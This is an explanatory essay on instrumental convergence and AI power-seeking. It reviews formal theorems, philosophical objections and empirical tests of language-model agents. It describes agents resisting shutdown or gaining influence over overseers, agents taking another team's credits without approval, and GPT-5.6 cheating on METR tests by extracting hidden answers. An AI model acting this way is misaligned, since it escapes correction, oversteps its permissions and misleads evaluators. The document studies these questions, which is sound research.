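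In the model, an indifferent agent leaves the Earth's energy alone only if collecting it would use more resources than it provided. A square metre of land gets about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that energy is still useful to an agent that has other sources. This counts against the suggestion that a powerful AI would ignore people because there is so much more energy in space. The agent does trade with people, but only while trade brings in more than force would, which weakens the argument that AI systems would cooperate because trade is useful.

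Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems add a statement of the conditions under which the argument holds. Their agent plans perfectly and is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's death or an improvement in its thinking only through special rules. The model therefore supports the forecast about resources better than the other items on the lists.

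### Counting goals by swapping rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on its present state and action. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving every state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that lets the agent collect the most reward. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

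Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single room, L, and the right branch leads to a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C. The robot can't turn back after choosing a branch, it stays forever in whichever room it enters, and only its long-run average reward counts. The four rooms have the rewards 10, 7, 4 and 1 in some order, and each of the 24 possible orders is a different goal.

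| Room with the reward of 10 | Number of goals | Best branch |
|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | Left |
| A | 6 | Right |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 6 | Right |

If a goal puts the 10 in L, swapping L's reward with that of A, B or C changes the best branch from left to right. Each goal that favours the left branch therefore corresponds to three that favour the right, so 18 of the 24 goals, or three quarters, favour the right. The proportion is the same for any four different rewards.

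Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the *orbit* of a reward function. They prove that if the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many goals in every orbit favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. The share in the example is three quarters, higher than this guaranteed minimum, because the right branch contains three separate copies of the left.

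If L represents being shut down, most goals in the example give the system a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts can kill the player. They keep the rules of movement but vary the reward function, so the player need not care about the usual score. In one position, moving left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes. If there were one end state on the left and 1,000 on the right, then by the argument from the fork, going right would be better for 1,000 of every 1,001 goals.

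In the fork example, however, three quarters of the goals also avoid room A, and the same is true of B and C. Any one room is unlikely to be the best, but avoiding shutdown keeps all three available. The result also depends on how finely we divide the states. If the robot could choose to be shut down on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and goals could reward those outcomes differently, there would be three end states on each side, and only half of the goals would favour the right branch.

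The argument matters most for steps that an agent can't undo. Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as, roughly, the best reward the agent could get from there, averaged over many goals. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A robot that could easily return to the fork would therefore lose very little by going left first.

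Most goals can favour an action that brings less power than the alternative. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds. Similarly, a central station gives a traveller more destinations than a local stop does, but most people may want to go somewhere on the local line. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about early results, Turner had thought there was a good chance of a general theorem that agents tend to seek states with more control over the future. He conceded, though, that one of the links he had shown between power and what most goals favour was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable.

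### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

No real agent is optimal except in the simplest environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Roughly, a decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing its goal is enough to change which outcomes it brings about.

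The argument doesn't require the robot to choose optimally. Suppose it enters the room with the highest reward 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It then goes right 30% of the time if the 10 is in L, and 90% of the time if the 10 is in A, B or C. So it is still more likely to go right for 18 of the 24 goals, as before. But if a fault makes the robot turn left whatever its goal, swapping the rewards doesn't change its choice, and the argument doesn't apply.

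A forum discussion by Jannes Elstner includes an informal version of the result for training: for most utility functions, an agent trained with a given optimizing process will take actions that give it access to a wide range of states. According to the discussion, this describes many agents, each trained on a different utility function. It doesn't establish that any one of them will behave this way. A forecaster also has to check that a real training method is retargetable. A system that first learns from human writing may keep some human habits through later training, as Cicero did with its excuses, and those habits could strengthen or weaken the tendency toward such actions.

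### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from instrumental convergence. He distinguishes three claims. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

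Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem allows for this. Thorstad's concern for other people corresponds to a large Δ, and the theorem predicts a robbery only if the money would be worth more to him than Δ. Arbital similarly argues that someone who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most of the goals they might have had. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much AI systems will care about the things they could damage.

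Thorstad thinks the usual arguments about badly chosen goals don't settle this. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since its goal would be undesirable, but that would hardly make it dangerous. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to be dangerous. In one, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In the other, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. In the inequality above, Δ is too small in the first case and the gain elsewhere is too large in the second. The theorem's conclusion depends on these values, which the theorem doesn't determine.

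In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The count of 18 out of 24 treats every goal in the orbit as equally likely, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose they want the robot to switch itself off when it finishes, and they succeed in giving L the highest reward 80% of the time. The right branch is then optimal only 20% of the time. Thorstad also cites results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without assumptions about designers, only a few kinds of means converge.

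Turner and colleagues had already accepted part of this point, writing that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Arbital's answer is that convergence describes a default. On this view, the thesis implies that designers who want an exception must build one deliberately, but it doesn't predict what any particular laboratory will build. Thorstad replies that this kind of defence shows only that designers should use some judgement. Anyone who thinks they will fail needs a separate argument, which the theorems don't provide.

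He also objects that keeping options open is different from gaining power over people. The theorem holds even when there are no people around, as in the example of the robot at the fork. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is more informative on this point because it can represent people living in a region that the agent strips of resources.

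Another objection is that the agents in the theorems differ from the ones people train. Thorstad complains that the agents in these arguments are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. Simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, captures only a small part of human thinking, and he expects it to be a poor model of a system that could outwit everyone. He also notes that a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward used in training. The extension to retargetable agents answers the narrower complaint that real agents are not optimal, but it still relies on changes in the training goal changing behaviour. For agents with limited abilities, Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that if a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate planner would too, provided it can work out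 how.

To support his point about understanding, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that a system can interpret a badly stated goal sensibly, but weaker evidence of what it would do during a long task in which a harmful step would help and nobody had asked about that step. If Bostrom is right that intelligence can accompany almost any final goal, an agent might understand the moral objection perfectly and still not be moved by it. Thorstad grants that someone could argue this about superintelligent agents, but insists that they can't simply assume it.

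## How much does a shared means tell us about a particular choice?

Even if more resources would help with almost any goal, an agent may not try to get them in a particular choice. Gallow gives himself as an example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might well fail. Similarly, an agent that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to gather resources or improve its own mind.

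Gallow therefore separates what would be useful to *have* from what would be rational to *pursue*, much as Thorstad separates goal realization from goal pursuit. The claim that an AI system "will be incentivised" to acquire resources could mean either. Gallow warns against arguing that resources would be useful to have, which is easier to establish, and then concluding that the system will pursue them.

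Suppose owning a rival's lorries would make the delivery system's average delivery a day faster. Negotiating to buy them would take six months and have a 40% chance of success, and it would occupy staff, making deliveries half a day slower in the meantime. Averaged over a year, the expected loss is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 days per delivery and the expected gain is ½ × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 days, so the system doesn't try to buy the lorries, though it would accept them as a gift.

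Some people have suggested to Gallow that such costs would be much lower for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about its desires. He is right about costs such as boredom, but the negotiations take time and staff that the system could have used for its goal, and greater skill can reduce the amount they take for many different goals. If a better negotiator had a 90% chance of success, the system would expect to gain 0.45 days and lose 0.25, so it would try to buy the lorries.

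### Useful compared with what?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about usefulness is incomplete. He asks what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more probable, but then we have to say more probable than what.

One could compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Sharadin tests this idea on an academic named Artie, who wants tenure, a permanent post. Artie has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will choose these three options are 88%, 10% and 2%. Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is therefore

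0.88 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% + 0.02 × 0.1%,

or about 91%. If he then decides to publish sporadically, his chance drops to 75%. By this measure, publishing sporadically works against his goal, which is absurd, since it is far better than never publishing.

Comparing an action with doing nothing fails too, because doing nothing is sometimes the best option and it can't be better than itself. Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Publishing sporadically *rather than never* promotes Artie's goal, but publishing sporadically *rather than regularly* does not.

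An agent with almost any goal would do better by acquiring an extreme amount of resources than by acquiring none. But this helps us predict its choice only if it has no other options. Sharadin gives the example of Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless there is nothing else to eat. Sharadin adds that we could prevent such a forced choice by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income.

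Sharadin argues against the more worrying claim that acquiring an extreme amount of a resource, rather than a moderate amount, promotes almost any goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would fail by becoming too rich.

The gum example assumes that extra resources can't raise the chance of success. An agent that cared only about the probability of getting the gum might spend a spare fortune on backup suppliers. If it also cared about cost, even a small cost would outweigh the gain, as in the cauldron example.

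Sharadin's argument is weaker for open-ended goals. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use more computers, so a moderate income wouldn't satisfy it. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so it may be the wrong choice even for an agent that could use everything it got. The point about difficulty becomes less persuasive as agents become more capable, as in the case of the lorries.

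Some philosophers hold instead that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world *fit* the goal better. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain counted improves the fit, but a larger bank balance doesn't, because money isn't part of the goal. Buying a notebook to record the count doesn't improve the fit either, yet a sensible counter would buy one. This account is therefore a poor basis for forecasts, and Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with one based on probability.

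### A model of unknown desires

Gallow treats an agent's desires as randomly chosen, to find out what a forecaster could predict without knowing the agent's goals. In his model, a *world* is a way everything could turn out, including what the agent does. Each world *W* has a number D(*W*), which is higher the better *W* satisfies the agent's desires. The agent maximizes expected utility as before, with D(*W*) as the utility of *W* and P_A(*W*) as the probability of *W* if the agent does act *A*.

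The forecaster doesn't know the numbers D(*W*), but makes three assumptions about them:

- The expected value of D(*W*) is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to be above this value by a given amount as below it by the same amount.
- The numbers are independent, so learning one of them says nothing about the others.

A *random agent* is a rational agent whose final goals we treat as drawn by chance because we don't know what they are.

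Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. This is because any set of desires can be reversed, so that a world that was 3 points above the expected value is now 3 points below it. The reversed desires are just as probable as the originals and favour the other act. An agent's first choice has to beat every alternative, so no act has more than a 50% chance of being the first choice.

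When there are three or more acts, some can still be more likely choices than others. Suppose that the numbers D(*W*) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One act leads to a single known world, another to either of two worlds with equal probability, and another to any of four. No world can result from more than one of these acts. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then √(Σ P_A(*W*)²), which gives these results:

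| Act | Worlds it could lead to | Standard deviation of expected utility | Chance of being the best act | Chance of being the worst act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain result | 1 | 1.00 | 38% | 38% |
| Coin toss | 2 | 0.71 | 33% | 33% |
| Four-way gamble | 4 | 0.50 | 29% | 29% |

Each act's chance of being the best matches the one in Gallow's own illustration. An act that could lead to many worlds is less often the best, and also less often the worst, because the average of several unrelated numbers is usually close to the middle. A random agent therefore tends to favour acts that leave less to chance.

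Gallow also proves that the agent chooses each of *n* acts with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). An act has a ½ probability of beating any one alternative, and if it has beaten some of them, it is more likely to beat the rest. This minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and only about 0.2% for ten, so it is negligible for a planner with thousands of options.

The preference for certainty doesn't favour the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own thinking can't foresee what it will decide afterwards, so the improvement leaves more to chance, and in the model the agent is slightly less likely to choose it. Gallow also stresses that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but a prediction of 500,000,000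 would still probably be wrong.

### Many plans that begin the same way

Stronger forecasts are possible when an agent makes a series of choices. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, an agent can take the prize on offer that day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. Suppose there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be the one the agent wants most. The agent takes the first prize only if it wants that one most, so it is 90% likely to wait on day one and 50% likely to wait on all of the first five days. But a forecaster has only a 10% chance of correctly naming the prize the agent will take.

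The agent tends to wait whether it is *resolute* or *sophisticated*. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it. It usually waits because most plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent decides each day by working out what it would choose later. It tends to wait because the best of the nine later prizes usually beats today's.

Similar reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list, keeping the same final goal. Suppose an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and could first change its desires so that it would choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever it now prefers. It may also care whether its desires change, so it could end up in three different worlds: *a* or *b* with its present desires, or *a* with new ones. If D(*W*) has the same distribution for all three, then two times out of three the agent's favourite is a world where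 it keeps its present desires. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on the list, though he can describe cases where an agent would do better by changing its desires.

An agent can tend to keep its options open without tending to stay alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it has the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most nine rounds. It then has ten plans, from playing zero rounds to playing nine, and is equally likely to choose any of them. Nine plans begin with roulette, so the agent plays at least one round 90% of the time, and it dies in about half of all games.

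This behaviour seems absurd because, in the model, being safe after no rounds and being safe after three rounds are unrelated worlds, which the agent may value very differently. An agent that wanted to deliver parcels or calculate pi would value the two almost equally, so it would have no reason to play.

Gallow also considers whether an agent would get rid of people to keep its options open. People might threaten its future choices, but they also present it with choices it would not otherwise have. A plan to remove them would leave much to chance, because it would depend on how they reacted. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but at best weakly supports Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

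### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a more general version of the thesis as it applies to power. His model has a fixed set of final outcomes. Each strategy open to an agent produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. On his account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

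Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about a random agent than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that no range of goals has a probability of zero, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

He distinguishes three grades of convergence by what a random agent does when it chooses between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Convergence is *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strict* if it is more likely to do so, and *absolute* if it does so with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. The grade depends on how one defines a larger set of lotteries.

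| What the more powerful position offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other position offers, with room for improvement in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other position offers after some outcomes swap places, and more | Weak |
| Every lottery the other position offers after some outcomes swap places, with room for improvement in every direction | Strict |

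Extra lotteries never lower the expected utility of the best one, and for some goals they raise it. If they allow improvement in every direction, they raise it for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, while a second lets the agent raise any one outcome to 50%, with 25% for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 in the first position and 0.625 in the second. It would accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome to reach the second position.

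Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then power is useful by definition, but only in the sense that birthday candles are useful when they require no sacrifice. Tarsney partly answers this objection by showing that agents will also accept some sacrifice or risk to get power, though how much depends on their goals.

Allowing outcomes to swap places lets us compare positions that offer control over different outcomes, but it can weaken the forecast of which position an agent will choose. In one of Tarsney's examples, one path gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. The other path reverses these numbers and also lets the agent raise the probability of outcome 2 to 2/3. This extra option helps only an agent that prefers outcome 2, which would have taken that path anyway. An agent with random preferences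 is therefore equally likely to take either path.

Tarsney argues that survival normally brings more power in this sense. A destroyed agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, which a surviving agent could also choose. Free information can only add to the lotteries an agent can choose from, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. He thinks the case for money and energy is less certain, since it assumes they help with every goal.

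Gallow, by contrast, says we should not give a random agent better than even odds of making choices that promote its survival. Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because their models describe outcomes differently. Tarsney lets different acts lead to the same outcome, so an agent that survives but does nothing can get the same outcome as one that is destroyed. In Gallow's model, these are different outcomes, and a random agent may prefer either.

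Which model fits an AI system better depends on whether the system has preferences about how an outcome comes about. A planner that judges plans only by average delivery time is closer to Tarsney's model. One that is also averse to taking power, whatever the result, is closer to Gallow's. Tarsney accepts that such aversions would rule out absolute convergence. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to think it is more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

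### Kinds of power that nobody can rank

Most real options open some possibilities and close others, so one position rarely offers everything another does. Tarsney proves that, without more information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher one.

His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent exclude one outcome, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the other nine at 1/12. The value of each position depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

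| Agent | Expected utility of excluding an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney's assumptions are consistent with almost all random agents being easy to please or almost all being hard to please. A forecaster therefore can't use these assumptions alone to predict which kind of control an agent will choose. The forecaster also needs to know something about how the agent got its goals.

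An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position has a higher expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But how much risk an agent would take to get it still depends on its goals. Suppose each of the ten outcomes has a 10% probability if the agent does nothing. It can instead make a bid that brings absolute power if it succeeds and the worst outcome if it fails. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.9 for the agent that is easy to please and 0.1 for the one that is hard to please. The first therefore makes the bid only if the chance of success is above 90%, while the second makes it at anything above 10%.

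Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will be a better guide to AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of relatively little use for predicting systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and seeking power carries great risks and closes off options such as a quiet private life. He leaves the exact probabilities to later research, but says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

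He also points out that an agent can have power without taking it from anyone else. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. They compete for power only if they want different toppings and won't give way.

### Are trained systems like random agents?

Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but grants that it's fair to think a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the other things it might want.

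One reader objected that Gallow's result about pairs of acts doesn't answer the question that matters, because a random agent can be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans even if most of the best plans begin with the same step. The reader imagined an agent with a million steps to change a world described by 1,000 numbers. At each step, it can make a small edit or improve its technology, which makes all its later edits larger. The reader expected that, for most random goals, the agent would do best to improve its technology early.

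A smaller example shows when this is right. Suppose an agent has ten steps to move a counter that starts at 0. In each step, it can move the counter up or down by 1 or leave it where it is. It can also spend the first step on technology that lets it move the counter by any whole number up to 10, in either direction, in each of the other nine. The counter can end on any of the 21 numbers from −10 to 10 without the technology, and on any of the 181 numbers from −90 to 90 with it. If the agent is equally likely to want any of those 181 numbers, it needs the technology in 160 cases, or 88%.

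The result changes if the agent cares about every detail of how the counter got there and values different histories independently, as in Gallow's model. If the numbers D(*W*) also have the same distribution, every complete history is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If each first step also leaves the same number of histories open, improving the technology is no more likely than any other first step. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what a random agent would do in the reader's example. An early step that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, but he thought those plans would also leave more to chance, and he couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

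Other readers objected to the independence assumption, because real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. This seems clearly right for trained systems. A planner trained to make deliveries fast will rate an average of 2.1 days almost as highly as 2.0, and its rating won't depend on which lorry carried which parcel. If similar worlds have similar values, a small edit mostly leads to worlds about as good as the present one, while a large edit can lead to much better ones. Technology and resources are then more useful than in Gallow's model, so correcting this assumption strengthens the case for instrumental convergence.

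Another objection is that "most goals" may have no sensible meaning. A reader argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is by how likely actual training methods are to produce them. Gallow had told an earlier critic that he used the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis, and that anyone who rejected it should propose another. The reader's proposal is a good one, but it requires experiments rather than proofs. Gallow also ends his paper by calling for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

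Thorstad's point about designers applies to Take or Wait too. Suppose developers try to train an agent to want the day-one prize, with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance that its desires end up random. The probability that it waits on day one is then only 30% × 90%, or 27%. If they try to make it want the last prize instead, the probability is 70% + 27%, or 97%.

Even the failures of training may be far from random. The creatures that Sims scored on speed fell over instead of walking, which still met his scoring criterion. A forecaster who knows the training objective can therefore guess at some likely mistakes. A random agent would be no more likely to make those mistakes than any others.

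*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) tries to avoid relying on any distribution over goals. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that needs time to achieve its goal would do better, other things being equal, if people were less likely to shut it down.

This argument doesn't depend on random desires, but Clark concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Suppose the goal is worth 100 points to the agent, and there is a 5% chance people will shut it down before it achieves anything. Removing that risk is worth 5 points, so if the agent would lose 8 points by resisting, it does better to comply. If it could gain influence over its overseers and lose only 2 points, it would do that instead. To predict its choice, a forecaster has to know the agent's options and estimate these losses. Clark also limits the argument to agents that regard their goals as settled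 and see no benefit in being corrected, because an agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to let people overrule it.

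## How well have people foreseen what AI agents do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from ideal agents and from programs built for one task, such as playing chess. Many of the systems firms now use are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it act over many steps. Researchers have begun to test whether these agents choose the means that the theory predicts.

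A forecast written down before an agent acts is better evidence of foresight than an explanation given afterwards, because the forecast can turn out wrong. Once an agent has done something strange, people can nearly always find a reason for it, and they could often have found an equally good reason for the opposite behavior.

### Does training by reward produce instrumental goals?

A simple reading of instrumental convergence suggests that a model should pursue instrumental goals more often after it is trained with rewards, because this training directly optimizes its behaviour for an objective. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The developers trained the model first to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers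 to worse ones, and finally with rewards based on automatic checks of its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios from a test called InstrumentalEval. Each scenario invites behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replication or deceiving people. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of this kind.

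| Point in training | Instrumental answers | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Most of the early rise happened before training by reward began. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, because the rate was between 34% and 41% at the five earlier steps the researchers tested. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also agreed with GPT-4o least often at step 200, on 55% of answers. The later fall is better supported. Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur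 about 2% of the time. The researchers' own tests also favour a real decrease, although the paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for them. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the scenarios could explain the pattern. Harmful-sounding language and two related features accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores. They also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words, which might also explain the pattern. Training by reward often makes models reason for longer, so the later copies may have reached the limit before proposing anything.

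The simple prediction was therefore wrong about the final model. This doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model answer a mathematics question, so rewarding correct answers does little to teach it either behavior. The test also records what a model writes about an imaginary situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

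A prompt's wording can change the results much more than this training did. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the same 76 scenarios on several Qwen3 models and ended each prompt with a short passage. One version told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption. Another forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. One model with 30 billion parameters gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time with the first passage and 2.8% with the second. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the model is highly retargetable, and a forecaster who knows its instructions can predict far more than one who knows only how it was trained.

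### When agents take a forbidden shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) observed actions instead of written answers. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on simulated computers. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to run out of credits. The agent can follow the official procedure by scaling the service down and asking for an extension, or it can take another team's credits without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took such a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

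The versions differ mainly in one feature at a time, so comparing them shows which features affect the choice. Each row of the table compares two sets of 210 runs.

| Change to the task | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Block the official route | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Make the policy vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | 8.1% | 0.5% |
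| Describe success as critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The first and fourth rows support both the idea that agents take these steps partly because the steps are useful and Sharadin's point that we have to name the alternative. When the official route is open, agents can succeed honestly instead of taking the shortcut, and they almost always do. When that route is blocked, the alternative is to fail, but the agents still refrained from taking the shortcut more than four times out of five.

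The official route was open in the last row's version, so even a perfect planner had no need of the shortcut. The result is therefore little evidence against the theory, which implies that an agent that cares more about success should accept more to get it. A version with critical stakes and a blocked route would test this better, but the experiment didn't include one.

Knowing which model was acting would have helped a forecaster a lot. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, each in about 17% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 also responded differently when the same blocked budget left them 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect two capable models to differ this way on the same task.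 Developers' training choices are a likely cause, as Thorstad's objection about designers would suggest.

It was also fairly predictable when the agent would take the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 83 cases in the records in which the agent had clearly taken the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. However, the researchers had put the shortcut there themselves, so they knew about it in advance, whereas a forecaster in an open environment has to work out which routes exist.

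### Cheating that testers expected but could not score

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, looks for specification gaming, which it calls cheating. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

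METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. The result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
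|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if we discard the five cheating attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon would seem to be below 16 hours by the first figure and above 16 hours by the other two.

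METR had evidently foreseen that models might cheat, because it already had a rule for scoring cheating. It learned how this model cheated only by examining what the model had done. If some cheating went undetected, even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

The rule also didn't give METR a usable forecast of the result. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. METR instead concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It made this forecast without examining the model's plans, much like using Elo ratings to predict the result of a chess game.

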